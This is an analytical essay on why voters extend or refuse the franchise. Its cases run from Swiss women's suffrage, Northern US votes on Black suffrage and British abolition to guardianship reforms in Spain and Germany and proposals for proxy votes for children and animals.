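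That experience probably reassured people, but support did not grow much more among men who had lived with it than among others. Between the two national votes, support rose from 60 to 91 per cent in Geneva, from 51 to 84 in Vaud and from 52 to 82 in Neuchâtel. It rose by about as many points in the country as a whole, although it had less room to rise in these three cantons.

Embarrassment also played a part. In 1968–69 the government wanted to join the European Convention on Human Rights with a reservation that would let it keep excluding women from voting. Many Swiss had thought of their country as the world's model democracy, and now learnt that others disagreed. Women marched on Bern in protest, the upper house dropped the plan, and both houses later voted unanimously to hold the referendum. Appiah's account of honour fits this episode much better than the refusal of 1959, though it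 explains Parliament's haste better than why two thirds of male voters agreed.

The evidence on Catholic voters is more direct. The Second Vatican Council, a meeting of bishops held between 1962 and 1965, modernised much of the Church's teaching. *How Vatican II influenced female enfranchisement* (2017) compares Catholic and Protestant municipalities in Swiss votes from 1919 to 1984 and finds that soon after the Council, support for women's suffrage rose in Catholic municipalities relative to Protestant ones. The Council did not give Catholic men a new material interest in women's votes or make women more dangerous. Unless Catholic areas were catching up with Protestant ones for some other reason in the same years, this is among the best evidence that a change of belief can change how existing voters vote.

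Appenzell Innerrhoden was the last Swiss canton to let women vote on cantonal matters, and its male voters never agreed to it. They decided these matters at a yearly open-air assembly, the Landsgemeinde, which repeatedly refused to admit women (Horizons, *Democratic participation doesn’t always promote equality*, 2026). The Federal Court overruled the assembly in 1990.

The same court had rejected women's claims to the vote in 1957 and similar arguments in 1887 and the 1920s. By 1990 it could apply an article on equal rights for men and women, which Swiss voters had added to the constitution in 1981. Women had been able to vote on that article, so their admission to national votes had helped create the legal means of ending their exclusion elsewhere.

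### When a vote is worth more

Many scholars blame direct democracy for Switzerland's delay in giving women the vote. *Explaining a Paradox of Democracy* (Koukal and Eichenberger, 2017) tests this using local results from referendums in which men voted on women's suffrage. It examines when strong direct democracy in a municipality made its men more likely to vote no.

Places with strong and weak direct democracy may also differ in religion, wealth and much else, so Koukal and Eichenberger used a method called difference-in-differences, which measures how the gap between two groups of places changes with the circumstances. Suppose men in places with strong direct democracy are 5 points less favourable than men elsewhere in one situation and 15 points less favourable in another. A lasting difference in conservatism could explain a 5-point gap in both situations, but not the extra 10 points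 in the second. The method works only if nothing else widened the gap.

Their results fit two opposing effects. Direct democracy made men more eager to enfranchise women, but it also gave them more to lose by doing so. Which effect was stronger depended on the conditions of each vote.

The condition from the discussion of sympathy (w × b > c) shows how this could happen. Suppose a man gives women's interests a weight (w) of 0.3. In a town where an elected council decides everything, a vote is worth 5 to a woman (b) and he loses 1 by sharing it (c). He agrees, because 0.3 × 5 is 1.5, which is more than 1. In a village where residents set taxes and plan roads at a meeting, a vote is worth 10 to her, but he loses 4 by sharing it. He refuses, because 3 is less than 4. If the question concerned only national elections, he would keep his power at the village meeting. His loss might then fall to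 1 while he still thought of a vote as precious, and he would agree more readily than the man in the town.

Men's refusal to give women the vote in a place with strong direct democracy doesn't show that they cared less about women, because they may have had more power to share.

### Northern voters and Black suffrage

In 1865 only five states, all in New England, let Black men vote on equal terms. Between 1865 and 1868, voters in Connecticut, Kansas, Missouri, Ohio, Wisconsin and Minnesota refused to do the same, Minnesota's twice, according to Crum's *The Unabridged Fifteenth Amendment*. Black people were only about 2 per cent of the population in the Northern states after the Civil War, so Black men could not have raised anybody's taxes and would seldom have decided an election. If voters readily admit groups too small to affect them much, white voters should have admitted Black men easily.

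Voters often refused by fairly small margins. Connecticut's voted no by 33,489 to 27,217 (Ballotpedia, *1865 ballot measures*), and Wisconsin's by a similar margin. *We Will Be Satisfied With Nothing Less*, a history of the Northern Black campaign for equal rights, attributes the defeats mainly to racial prejudice. Fear that freed people would move north may have worsened that prejudice, and Democrats warned that political equality would lead to social equality and intermarriage. Most Republican voters supported reform, but enough Republicans stayed home or voted with the Democrats to defeat it.

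White Northerners supported voting rights for Black men in the South but refused them in their own states (Smithsonian Magazine, 2021). Southern Black voters would help the Republicans in the defeated states, and white Northerners did not have to share their own towns' elections with them.

In 1868, voters in Iowa and Minnesota approved Black suffrage after rejecting it in earlier votes. Iowa's voters had rejected it by about nine to one in 1857. Minnesota's approved it at the third attempt, with nearly 57 per cent in favour, after Republicans moved the question from a separate ballot paper to the presidential ballot. The Minnesota Historical Society's *African American Suffrage in Minnesota, 1868* reports that 97 per cent of those who voted for president also answered the suffrage question, while fewer than 70 per cent answered two other questions on a separate paper. Nearly 40,000 of the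 almost 44,000 people who voted for the Republican candidate, Ulysses S. Grant, supported Black suffrage. Opinion may have shifted since 1867, but the party had also found a way to get its own voters to answer the question.

Black men in Wisconsin gained the vote through a court ruling in 1866, within months of a referendum that had denied it to them. Voters had approved Black suffrage in 1849 by 5,265 to 4,075, but officials set the result aside because most people who voted in that election had not answered the suffrage question. Voters then rejected Black suffrage in 1857 and again in 1865. Ezekiel Gillespie, a Black leader in Milwaukee, sued after officials would not register him, and the state's supreme court ruled that the 1849 vote had been valid all along.

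### How the Fifteenth Amendment went round the voters

The 1868 Republican platform promised that Northern states could keep deciding for themselves whether Black men could vote. A few months after the party won the election, the outgoing Congress passed the Fifteenth Amendment, which forbids any state to deny the vote because of race.

The amendment then needed ratification by the legislatures of 28 of the 37 states. Crum counts 17 states that let Black men vote in January 1869 and 17 that discriminated against them. Black men could also vote in the other three, which were waiting for Congress to readmit them. Even if all twenty states with Black voters ratified, at least eight others had to do so as well. The legislatures of Connecticut, Kansas and Ohio ratified the amendment although their voters had recently rejected Black suffrage.

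Much of the remaining support came from Southern legislatures that Black men had helped to elect after Congress made those states enfranchise them in 1867. Crum (2022) calls the amendment the first part of the Constitution that was clearly ratified because of Black men's votes. Voters whom an outside power had enfranchised in one region thus helped to extend the franchise in another, much as women elsewhere in Switzerland did for the women of Appenzell.

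Republican motives were mixed. Senator William Stewart of Nevada said during the war that the United States "was made for white men". He later came to think that Black suffrage was right and that Black votes would keep his party in power, and he wrote the Senate's version of the amendment. Many moderates wanted to settle the matter so that Democrats could no longer use it against them. These political advantages mattered to the party but would have mattered much less to an individual voter. Southern states later took the vote away from most Black men.

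### Foreigners and sixteen-year-olds

Voters still refuse to extend the franchise when governments ask them, as they did in Luxembourg's advisory referendum of June 2015. One question was whether to let foreign residents vote in national elections if they had lived in the country for ten years and had already voted in its local or European elections. About 78 per cent of voters said no. Another question was whether to lower the voting age from 18 to 16, and about 81 per cent said no.

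Foreigners made up nearly half of Luxembourg's population, so existing voters could reasonably have expected them to change policy. That does not explain why the proposal to let people aged 16 and 17 vote did slightly worse, since they were few and many were the voters' own children. Some people may have been voting against the government, which also lost a third question, on limiting ministers' terms, by about 70 per cent to 30. Parliament later made it easier for foreigners to become citizens, and so to vote, by cutting the required residence from seven years to five.

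Swiss cantons have held many referendums on giving foreigners the vote. Eichenberger, Koukal and Schafer (2019), in *Enfranchising Foreigners*, studied 35 of them and found less support where residents felt that foreigners threatened their culture or economic position. This is the opposite of the threat account, in which a sense of threat leads incumbents to extend the franchise. The difference is probably that these voters feared how foreigners might use the vote, or simply their presence, and did not expect a revolt if they refused.

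Only two Swiss cantons, Jura and Neuchâtel, let foreigners vote in cantonal elections and referendums. Jura has done so since it became a canton in 1979, and Neuchâtel since 2000. Both granted this right in a new constitution, as Wyoming and Utah had done for women, so their voters did not have to approve it separately.

### Which questions reach the ballot

The referendums that took place are not a fair sample of how people would have voted. A legislature usually had to call the vote, and politicians who expected to lose often blocked it. In 1865, Republican leaders in six large Northern states, including New York, Pennsylvania and Ohio, prevented a popular vote on Black suffrage. Studer cites the historian Yvonne Voegeli, who found that eight Swiss proposals for women's suffrage reached the voters before the Second World War, while governments or parliaments stopped twelve.

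Supporters also avoided calling votes. In 1929, about 250,000 people, some 80,000 of them men, signed a Swiss petition for women's suffrage. The men's signatures were enough to force a national vote thirty years before the first one took place, but the organisers did not ask for one. Where leaders on both sides avoid votes they expect to lose, the recorded results make voters look more willing to extend the franchise than they were.

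Other rules have the opposite effect. From 1902, campaigners in Oregon could put a question on the ballot by petition. They did so four times between 1906 and 1912 and lost three of those votes. Opponents of a reform can also ask for a referendum because they expect it to block the reform, which may be why Lord Udny-Lister proposed one on votes at 16.

Repeated attempts also make the results harder to interpret. Only 28 per cent of the American proposals passed, but half of the states that voted eventually approved one. States could vote again after a defeat, and once a proposal passed, the new voters would defend it. If opinion never changed and each attempt had a one-in-four chance of passing, the chance of at least one success would be 68 per cent after four attempts and 82 per cent after six. A late success in a state like Oregon is therefore weak evidence that men had changed their minds.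 The Swiss reversal is much stronger evidence, because support doubled and there had been only one earlier national vote.

Even in a secret ballot, votes can reflect other people's influence as well as what voters want for themselves. *Landholding inequality, social control, and mass opposition to suffrage extension* examines four Swiss votes on wider suffrage between 1866 and 1877. Ordinary citizens were less willing to extend the vote in districts where a few people owned much of the land. The study attributes this to the influence of local elites, whose power some of the men who voted no may have been protecting.

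## Has any group been admitted without power of its own?

Most groups that won the vote had some leverage. Women could canvass for candidates long before they could vote for them, and Black men in the South could help keep the Republicans in power. To test whether persuasion alone is enough, we need a case where people could neither harm nor reward existing voters, and where helping them cost those voters enough to notice. The most expensive case on record gave people protection rather than the vote.

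### What Britain gave up to end the slave trade

Between 1791 and 1805, British ships carried 52 per cent of the Africans taken across the Atlantic as slaves. British colonies, which depended on slave labour, produced more than half of the world's sugar. Parliament still banned the slave trade in 1807. In 1833 it passed a law to free the slaves in the West Indies, and the Royal Navy pursued other countries' slave ships until the 1860s.

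Kaufmann and Pape, in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, estimate that the campaign against the Atlantic slave trade cost Britain an average of 1.78 per cent of national income a year from 1808 to 1867. Over sixty years, that adds up to about one year's national income.

| Source of loss | Share of national income per year |
|---|---|
| Lost slave trade, including supplies to traders | 0.55% |
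| Lower exports to the British West Indies | 0.54% |
| Higher sugar prices | 0.24% |
| Lost business carrying sugar | 0.23% |
| Lower exports to West Africa | 0.17% |
| Compensation to slave owners | 0.09% |
| Lost customs revenue | 0.08% |
| Naval, legal and diplomatic campaign | 0.05% |

These items add up to 1.95 per cent. The published total is correct only if it excludes the exports to West Africa, which may overlap with the supplies to slave traders.

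Government spending on the campaign and on compensation came to only 0.14 per cent a year, less than the 0.23 per cent that rich countries gave in foreign aid with no commercial conditions between 1975 and 1996. Most of the rest of the estimated cost is business that Britons gave up. Ships and money that left the slave trade could earn something elsewhere, so the true cost was probably smaller. About 5,000 Britons also died in the campaign, mostly from disease.

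Many Britons knew what they stood to lose from abolition. In Sheffield, 769 cutlers petitioned against the slave trade in 1789, although they expected to lose exports to Africa. The historian Eric Williams argued in 1944 that Britain abolished slavery because it no longer paid, but Kaufmann and Pape report that later research has discredited this view. British sugar production was still growing when Parliament banned the slave trade.

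### How a religious minority got its way

Most Britons thought slavery immoral by the mid-eighteenth century, but hardly anyone campaigned against it before the 1780s. In Asterisk's *Making Sense of Moral Change*, the historian Christopher Leslie Brown discusses this gap between holding a principle and feeling compelled to act on it.

The people who did act were mainly Dissenters, Protestants such as Quakers, Baptists and Methodists who worshipped outside the Church of England. Kaufmann and Pape argue that concern for Africans was not their main motive. Many believed God would punish England for allowing slavery. They also saw slavery as part of the same corruption that kept them out of universities and public office, since bishops and aristocrats supported the planters who persecuted their missionaries. Believers who expected to suffer themselves if slavery continued could accept a high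 cost to end it, even if they cared little about the slaves' welfare (a low w in the condition w × b > c). But they expected God's punishment because they had already concluded that slavery was wrong.

The three largest Dissenting groups made up only about 6 per cent of English adults in the mid-1830s, but about 21 per cent of the electorate, because many Dissenters were middle-class townspeople who gained the vote in 1832. Between 1835 and 1857, the gap between the two main parties' shares of the national vote never exceeded 16 points.

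Suppose 21 voters in 100 put abolishing slavery above every other issue, and the other 79 split 41 to 38 between two parties. If the weaker party backs abolition, it gains the 21. Even if five of its voters defect to its rival over the cost, it wins by 54 to 46. If ten defect, it loses by 49 to 51. A minority can therefore impose a large total cost on a country if few other people mind their share enough to change party. In practice, many Dissenters already voted Whig. The Wesleyan Methodists, about 8 per cent of the electorate, were the most likely to switch, because they were otherwise fairly conservative.

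Kaufmann and Pape call this arrangement a "saintly logroll". In an ordinary logroll, two groups support each other's favourite measures. Here the party adopts the moral cause, but the cause's supporters agree on little else, so the party can't count on them for other measures. In 1841 the Whig government proposed to end the duties that protected British sugar from cheaper sugar grown by slaves abroad. Thirty-three Whig members deserted over the proposal, and the government fell. By 1846 enough people wanted cheap sugar for Parliament to equalise the duties, which increased the demand for slaves in Brazil and Cuba.

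Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807, before Dissenters had many votes. Only about 30 members of the Commons were firmly committed to abolition, and about as many firmly supported the planters. A Whig-led coalition passed the ban, and enough conservatives accepted it because it was popular and threatened them less than a reform of Parliament would have. About 390,000 people had signed petitions against the trade in 1791–92. The enslaved therefore benefited from the pressure the British public could put on its rulers.

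### Jamaica and the compensation of owners

Enslaved people also had leverage of their own. A revolt that began in 1791 ended slavery in Haiti. At the end of 1831, tens of thousands of enslaved people in Jamaica revolted, and many of them burned plantations. Kaufmann and Pape mention this revolt mainly because the planters' response disgusted the British public. Militias killed hundreds of Black people, burned Methodist and Baptist churches, and tried to court-martial two missionaries.

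Fear may also have mattered. In 1832 Thomas Buxton, who led the abolitionists in the Commons, warned of civil war in the colonies if slavery continued. Parliament voted for emancipation in 1833. But that was also the first year of the reformed House of Commons, where 140 to 200 members had pledged to support emancipation, so we cannot tell from the dates how much the revolt contributed.

Parliament gave the slave owners £20 million and the slaves nothing. The freed people had to keep working for their former owners as "apprentices" until 1838. Most abolitionists opposed the payment, but a Parliament still full of wealthy men did not want to set a precedent for taking property without compensation. The payment also moved much of the cost from a few owners, who would have fought it hard, to taxpayers who each paid a little.

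The naval campaign against foreign slave traders is a better test of conviction, because Africans on their way to Brazil or Cuba could neither threaten nor reward British voters. At its peak around 1850, the campaign used over 14 per cent of the fleet, according to Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025). British patrols freed some 150,000 people but had only a modest effect on the trade until Brazil banned it in 1850. Kaufmann and Pape give Britain more credit, because British warships had entered Brazilian harbours and burned slave ships a few months before the ban.

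Existing voters can therefore pay a substantial cost for people who have no power over them. But Kaufmann and Pape chose this case because it was the most expensive they could find, so it is weak evidence of how often voters will do so. Parliament also ended slavery without giving the freed people a vote in British elections.

### Spain and Germany admit people with guardians

The closest precedent for giving the vote itself to people without power of their own is the recent enfranchisement of adults whom courts had placed under guardianship or declared unfit to vote. Many of them have intellectual disabilities, and some cannot follow an election.

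Until 2018, Spanish judges could take the vote from people they declared legally incapable and from some psychiatric patients. *Ley Orgánica 2/2018, de 5 de diciembre* (Boletín Oficial del Estado, 2018) abolished this power and cancelled every existing ban. About 100,000 people, roughly 0.3 per cent of the electorate, regained the vote. The law's preamble gives equality and Spain's international commitments as reasons. The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities had been in force in Spain since 2008, and in 2011 the committee that monitors it had told Spain to change this rule.

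The convention may not have required so much. The jurist Gálvez Muñoz (2020) calls the supposed obligation a fallacy in *Una visión crítica de la Ley Orgánica 2/2018*. If that is right, Spain's parliament did more than it had to, as the persuasion account would predict. But many members may have believed they had no choice.

*La tramitación parlamentaria de la reforma del sufragio* (Fernández Esquer, 2019) traces the law to CERMI, a federation of disability organisations. CERMI approached the parties, and the Socialists in Madrid's regional assembly introduced a bill in October 2016. The conservative People's Party, which governed Spain, wanted judges to keep the power to exclude people case by case. It gave way only after losing office in June 2018, when an election seemed near and its parliamentary group had new leaders. It then agreed a compromise with CERMI, and CERMI persuaded most of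 the other parties to accept it. Both houses passed the law unanimously.

The party seems to have changed its mind partly for electoral reasons. If each of the 100,000 people had four close relatives with the vote, those relatives would make up about 1 per cent of the electorate. No organised group stood to lose from the reform. People with little power of their own can therefore benefit from the votes of people who care about them.

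Under the compromise, people must vote "consciously, freely and voluntarily". In March 2019, Spain's electoral board told polling staff that they could record the names of disabled voters who did not seem to be doing so. A week later, after protests, the board removed the reference to disability, but staff could still record the name of anyone they suspected of not meeting the requirement.

In Germany, the change came through a court. The law denied the vote to anyone for whom a judge had appointed a guardian to manage all their affairs. In 2013 this affected 81,220 people, or 1.3 for every 1,000 eligible voters. The governing parties had promised to end the exclusion, according to Eurac Research's *Political Participation as a Fundamental Right*, but had not done so when the Federal Constitutional Court (2019) ruled on a complaint by eight people.

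The court objected that the law decided arbitrarily who could vote. Suppose two women are equally unable to manage their affairs. One has a family that looks after everything, so she needs no guardian and keeps the vote. The other has nobody, so a judge appoints a guardian and she loses the vote. The court held that this difference had nothing to do with voting. It also ruled that neither tradition nor the danger of others manipulating these votes justified the exclusion.

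The ruling allowed Germany to exclude people who cannot make a political choice of their own even with help, and the court found that the UN convention allows this too. The Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, chose to admit them anyway. The parties then disagreed about whether the change should apply to the European election in May 2019. Three opposition parties asked the court to step in, and in April it ordered that people under full guardianship could register in time.

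These voters also had influential allies. Inclusion Europe's *Decision of the German Constitutional Court* (2019) credits the case to the disability association Lebenshilfe and eight other organisations. Lebenshilfe's chair, Ulla Schmidt, was a Social Democratic member of the Bundestag, according to DW's *Germany* (2019).

Persuasion explains these reforms better than any other account. Nobody expected people under guardianship to riot, and the new voters were too few to change which services politicians offered or to decide an ordinary election, though their relatives may have mattered to the parties.

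The reforms have serious limits as a precedent for other groups, however. Existing voters gave up almost nothing. The people admitted were fellow citizens who lacked the vote only because of an exception to a general rule, so supporters only had to argue against the exception, not for a new kind of voter. Existing voters also had a personal interest in the reforms, because anyone might develop dementia or have a disabled child, but nobody is at risk of becoming a member of another species.

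Many of the people admitted could also speak for themselves, as the complainants in Germany did. Those who cannot form any political choice gained a right they cannot use. The German court ruled out letting guardians vote for them, because it held that voting is a personal right.

### Children, whose parents cannot vote for them

Children have many legal protections but no vote. In 1833, the year it voted to free the slaves, the British Parliament barred children under nine from most textile mills without considering whether they should vote.

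In *Give Parents the Vote*, Kleinfeld and Sachs (2025) argue that protection of this kind is not enough. They blame children's lack of votes for American schools staying closed during the COVID pandemic after bars and restaurants had reopened. They propose letting parents cast an extra vote for each child. Court-appointed guardians would do the same for adults who cannot vote because of mental incapacity.

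Of every 100 American citizens, 23 are children, 19 are parents living with them, and 58 are other adults. Parents now have 19 of the 77 possible votes, or 25 per cent. If they also voted for their children, they would have 42 of 100 votes. The other adults' share would fall from 75 per cent to 58. They would still have a majority, but they would give up much more than German voters did in 2019.

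Supporters of letting parents vote on behalf of their children have ranged from the left-wing philosopher Cornel West to J. D. Vance, who raised the idea in 2021 and later became vice president. National Catholic Register's *Should Parents Vote on Behalf of Their Kids?* reported in 2024 that Vance was not pushing for it. Politicians have proposed versions of it in Germany, Hungary, Sweden and France, but none has become law. *Give children the right to vote?* (Micah, 2003) describes a German campaign for a constitutional amendment to give everyone a vote from birth, with parents casting it for their children. The campaign's supporters hoped that politicians would pay more attention to families and that couples would have more children.

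Critics doubt that parents would represent their children. Stephanopoulos, in *Give Young Adults The Vote*, agrees that children's exclusion distorts policy but objects that today's parents are on average much more conservative than their children. Parents might therefore use the extra votes to support policies their children would oppose. Fishkin, in *It Takes a Village . . . But Let the Teenagers Vote*, objects to proxies altogether. In his view, a parent choosing a child's medical treatment decides for that child, while a voter helps decide for the whole community, so every voter should have an equal say.

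Children have more devoted allies than any other excluded group but still cannot vote, so sympathetic allies are not enough. The main obstacle is how parents vote rather than how many of them there are. They make up about a quarter of potential American voters, a slightly larger share than the Dissenters had in Britain, but they divide between the parties over many other questions, and few would change their vote over proxy votes for children. In Britain, conviction produced reforms that required large sacrifices because a minority would vote on slavery alone. People under guardianship did not need such a minority because admitting them required little sacrifice.

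### When incumbents take the vote back

Some women in New Jersey gained the vote in 1776 without any known campaign. The state's first constitution gave it to "all inhabitants" with property worth £50. This included unmarried women and free Black people but excluded wives, who could not own property. *Women's Suffrage in New Jersey 1776–1807* (Curry-Ledbetter, 2020) finds no evidence that women had petitioned for the vote. Some historians think the legislators included women by accident. Curry-Ledbetter thinks it was deliberate, since the legislators had earlier considered a version that said "he", and that they made the franchise broad because they needed support in the Revolution.

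Party advantage soon became a factor. In 1790 the dominant faction, which expected women to vote conservative, passed an election law for seven counties that referred to voters as "he or she". As elections became closer after 1797, each party accused the other of manipulating women's votes and using them for fraud. In 1807 the legislature took the vote from women and free Black people. The Museum of the American Revolution's *Discovering America's First Women Voters, 1800* identifies 163 women on nine surviving poll lists, so women had certainly used the vote. But they had no organisation to defend their right to it, and neither party depended on them enough to protect that right.

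Black men in the South were far more numerous, and the Fifteenth Amendment was supposed to protect their right to vote. But white Southerners used violence and fraud to keep many from the polls, especially after the last federal troops stopped protecting Republican governments there in 1877. From 1890 the Southern states also introduced poll taxes, literacy tests and other rules that did not mention race but which officials used to exclude Black voters. In Louisiana, the number of registered Black voters fell from about 130,000 in 1896 to about 1,300 in 1904.

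These losses are a problem for Acemoglu and Robinson's assumption that nobody can withdraw the vote once people have it. Black Southerners were a majority of the population in Mississippi and South Carolina, but their numbers did not protect them because their white opponents controlled the state governments and most of the means of force. A bill for federal supervision of elections failed in the Senate in 1891, and the Supreme Court upheld Mississippi's new voting rules in 1898. Most Black Southerners could not vote freely again until Congress passed the Voting Rights Act in 1965, after years of protest by the civil rights movement.

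## What the four accounts imply for animals

Black Southerners won back the vote partly through their own marches, boycotts and lawsuits, which animals cannot organise. In *Animals and the Frontiers of Citizenship*, Kymlicka and Donaldson (2014) argue that farm animals and pets should count as citizens, but acknowledge that these animals cannot vote, debate, mobilise or rebel. The case of animals therefore shows what each account predicts for a group with no leverage.

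### No revolution to prevent

In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, everything the poor receive depends on the chance that a revolution is possible in a given year. If the chance is 1 in 100, the poor wait a century on average, but then the elite has to give them the vote. If the chance is zero, the elite never shares votes or money.

Farm animals are worse off than the poor in the model. The elite refuses to share with the poor but lets them keep the income from their own capital, whereas people take animals' milk, eggs and bodies.

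Humans can cause unrest on animals' behalf, as activists have done by breaking into farms and laboratories. But these activists already have the vote, so a government cannot calm them by granting it. It has to offer them something for the animals, and it can stop once the activists are satisfied, even if the animals' lives have not improved much.

The Dutch philosopher Eva Meijer argues in *When Animals Speak* (2019) that animals already speak and act politically. One of her cases is the geese near Amsterdam's Schiphol Airport, whose presence has caused political tensions, according to Metapsychology's review of the book. Geese can bring down an airliner, so they could do people far more harm than the Swing rioters did. The Dutch authorities have killed them in large numbers.

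A riot helps an excluded group bargain only if the authorities believe it will stop once they meet the group's demands. Geese endanger aircraft, but they cannot promise to stay off a runway in return for a marsh elsewhere, and political representation would not make them less dangerous. The authorities therefore compare the cost of killing the geese with the cost of luring them away. If a marsh is cheaper, they may provide one, but they do not have to share power with the geese.

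Kymlicka and Donaldson describe a case that looks more like a strike. Two oxen, Bill and Lou, ploughed the fields of Green Mountain College in Vermont for ten years. When Lou injured his leg, Bill refused to work with a new partner. The college decided to kill both and serve them as hamburgers, although a sanctuary had offered to keep them free of charge. A strike works when the employer needs the worker back, but once Bill refused to work, he was worth more to the college as meat than as a plough animal.

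But it did give people evidence of what he wanted. Animal resistance resembles the women's petition of 1866 in this way, since the petition informed Parliament without threatening it. Meijer's argument therefore supports the persuasion account better than the threat account. So does Donaldson and Kymlicka's more recent book, *Animals and the Right to Politics*. According to *Doing Politics with Animals* (2025), Meijer's interview with Donaldson, the book argues that animals are entitled to collective self-determination. Such an entitlement would give people a reason to respect animals' choices, but animals would have no way to enforce it.

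### Parties court the humans who care

Animals cannot vote, so a party that helps them can win votes only from humans. Six European animal parties campaigned together in 2024 under the slogan "Animals can't vote, but you can!", as the Party for the Animals reported in *European Parties Reshape the Political System by Advocating for Animal Representation* (2024). The Party for the Animals, the Dutch member of this alliance, entered its national parliament in 2006, the first animal party in the world to do so. By 2010 it had two of the 150 seats in the lower house, according to Vink's *The open society and its animals* (2019).

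Such voters can tip a close election, as the Dissenters could over slavery, but a smaller group can win only reforms that drive away fewer of a party's other voters. If 4 voters in 100 put animals first and the others split 49 to 47, the weaker party wins by taking up the animals' cause, but loses if even two of its original 47 switch to the other party over the reform. It can therefore back only reforms that hardly anybody would change party over. A ban on fox hunting may be such a reform, but a ban on cheap meat is not.

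Parties would have another reason to enfranchise animals if humans voted on their behalf, though the animals might not benefit. The US Constitution of 1787 counted three fifths of the slaves when it allotted seats in the House of Representatives. The slaves could not vote, so the extra seats gave more power to the states that enslaved them. Similarly, a party that farmers support might favor giving cows the vote if it expected farmers to cast those votes.

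### Enough voters without them

Where nearly all adults can vote, the electorate may already be too large for politicians to win with favours. If so, voters have no reason under the public-goods account to extend the franchise to animals.

Proxy votes might even bring back the favours. In the country of 120 people, where everyone can vote and sewers are worth 3 units to each person, a party can offer favours worth more than the sewers to only 39 people. Suppose the country adds 60 votes for its animals, cast by proxies who think only of their own gain.

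| Who casts the animals' votes | Votes that favours can buy | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody, as there are none | 39 of 120 | 33% |
| 60 people, with one extra vote each | 78 of 180 | 43% |
| One person, with all 60 | 99 of 180 | 55% |

If one proxy casts all 60 votes, a candidate can win them all by offering favours to just that person, so the country gets no sewers.

Voters may still want some protection for animals because it protects people too. Cordeiro-Rodrigues and Duan (2024), in *Representing Animals*, point out that crowding, stress and poor ventilation on factory farms help viruses spread, including between species. Someone who cares nothing for hens could want them to have more space, much as the Victorian middle class wanted drains in poor districts. But measures that protect people may also harm the hens. During outbreaks of bird flu, governments kill whole flocks and order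 farmers to keep free-range birds indoors. Fear of disease can therefore lead to rules about farms, but it gives voters no reason to let anyone speak for the animals.

### Thirty animals for every voter

The remaining account is persuasion, in which an incumbent agrees to a reform when w × b > c. Here b is the benefit to animals, c is the incumbent's loss, and w is the weight he gives to an animal's welfare compared with his own. Animals cannot offer him anything in return, so his only reason to agree is concern for their welfare.

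The number of animals affects both sides of the condition. According to figures from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, people slaughter more than 80 billion land animals for food each year, about ten for every human being. The ratio is higher in the Netherlands, where Niko Koffeman, a senator for the Party for the Animals, spoke in a 2010 debate of 500 million suffering animals, about 30 for every inhabitant.

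Suppose better housing costs a voter €1 a year per animal and is worth as much to the animal as €10 is to him. If he gives the animal's gain a weight w of 0.15, he values it at €1.50, so he should agree however many animals there are. For 30 animals he would pay €30 for a benefit he values at €45. But many people limit what they will spend on others. If he will not give up more than €20 a year for animals, whatever the benefit, he would agree to the reform for 15 animals and refuse it for 30.

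Existing voters would lose much more if animals also had votes. If every animal in Koffeman's figure had a vote equal to a human's, proxies would cast about 97 per cent of all Dutch votes. Men in the American West could give women the vote knowing that men would still outvote them, but no human electorate could expect to outvote the animals' proxies. Reformers would have to limit the animals' votes to certain subjects or to a small share of the total, and each limit would also reduce what the animals gain.

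People also disagree about b, the benefit to the animals. Cordeiro-Rodrigues and Duan report that Portuguese bullfighters claim the bull feels excitement rather than pain. A voter who believes this and cares a great deal about bulls will vote to keep bullfighting.

Concern for some animals need not extend to others. At the time of the 2010 debate, the Dutch government planned to create 500 special police posts to deal with animal cruelty while cutting €19 million from the agencies that enforced welfare rules on farms. Koffeman asked whether the new police would protect only cats and dogs. The prime minister, Mark Rutte, replied, "I am prime minister of all animals", and the discussion turned to jokes.

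### Does everything depend on altruism?

Reform can succeed in several ways without most voters caring much, even though the four accounts seem to imply that animals can gain a political voice only if humans are altruistic. Kymlicka and Donaldson come close to saying that altruism is necessary, since they accept that shared citizenship would depend on human good will.

A minority can be enough if it holds the balance between parties. A court can also act where politicians have not, as Germany's did for people under guardianship. Some humans also have interests that coincide with the animals', such as people who fear disease and perhaps small farmers who want stricter rules for their larger competitors. But economic interests usually work against animals. In *Can Democracy Ever Favour Animal Advocacy?*, Garner notes that majority opinion produced a law against fox hunting in Britain, but thinks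 that businesses that profit from using animals more often prevent such opinion from becoming law.

Whether animals gain protection through a minority of voters or through the courts, some people have to care about them. Either voters must put animals first, or campaigners must bring a case under a law that earlier legislators wrote. Self-interest is an exception, because a voter who fears bird flu may support protections for birds without caring about them. But that support lasts only as long as the danger, which a good vaccine could end. Animals can therefore gain a say in politics only if some humans, though not necessarily a majority, are altruistic, while self-interest is sometimes enough for limited protection.

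Vink argues that institutions should oblige humans to consider animals' interests, whether or not they feel generous. Generous people would have to create these institutions, but the institutions could then make generosity less necessary. For example, if constitutional changes need two thirds of a 100-member parliament, supporters need 67 votes to add a clause protecting animals, but only 34 to block its later removal.

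Germany added animal protection to its constitution in 2002. A government can still weaken a protection like this without repealing it, for instance by cutting the budget for inspections. People who lose their rights in this way can complain and organise, as Black Southerners did when states kept them from voting despite the Fifteenth Amendment. Animals can't do either, so they depend on legislators outside the governing majority to notice.

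### Who would appoint the proxies?

Proxies are meant to give animals some of the leverage they lack. Powell observes in *Multispecies Democracy* (2025) that arguments for giving animals votes directly have not held up, and that advocates want humans to voice animals' concerns instead. In Meijer's latest proposal, some beings in an assembly would speak for themselves and humans would represent others, according to New Books in Animal Studies' *Eva Meijer, "Multispecies Assemblies"* (2025). But a proxy can use this power for someone else's benefit, so it matters who chooses the proxies and who can dismiss them.

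Ioan-Radu Motoarcă's *Animal Voting Rights*, published in *Analysis* in 2023, makes the most literal proposal, that animals should have votes and appointed humans should cast them on the animals' behalf. He starts from the principle that everyone affected by a government's decisions should have a part in making them. He answers the objection that animals cannot understand elections by arguing that nobody has found an acceptable test for separating competent from incompetent humans. The proxies would vote only on matters such as farming standards, fishing rules and pet care, according to Oxford University Press's summary, *Should animals have voting rights?* IFLScience's *Animals should be able to vote on issues that matter to them* quotes him as saying that proxies could vote on the size of chicken cages but not on bankruptcy reform.

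This limit works in a referendum on cages, but not in a parliamentary election. In a post for OUPblog, Motoarcă suggests that the animals' votes could go to candidates who promise food for rabbits or sheds for horses. Once elected, those candidates would also vote on other matters, such as bankruptcy reform.

Cordeiro-Rodrigues and Duan describe the proxies in this plan as a neutral committee of scientific experts. The political parties would choose the experts by agreement, so a party close to the meat industry could block any expert it disliked. The experts would also have to stand for re-election. The proxies would therefore answer to humans, including those whose conduct they were supposed to restrain.

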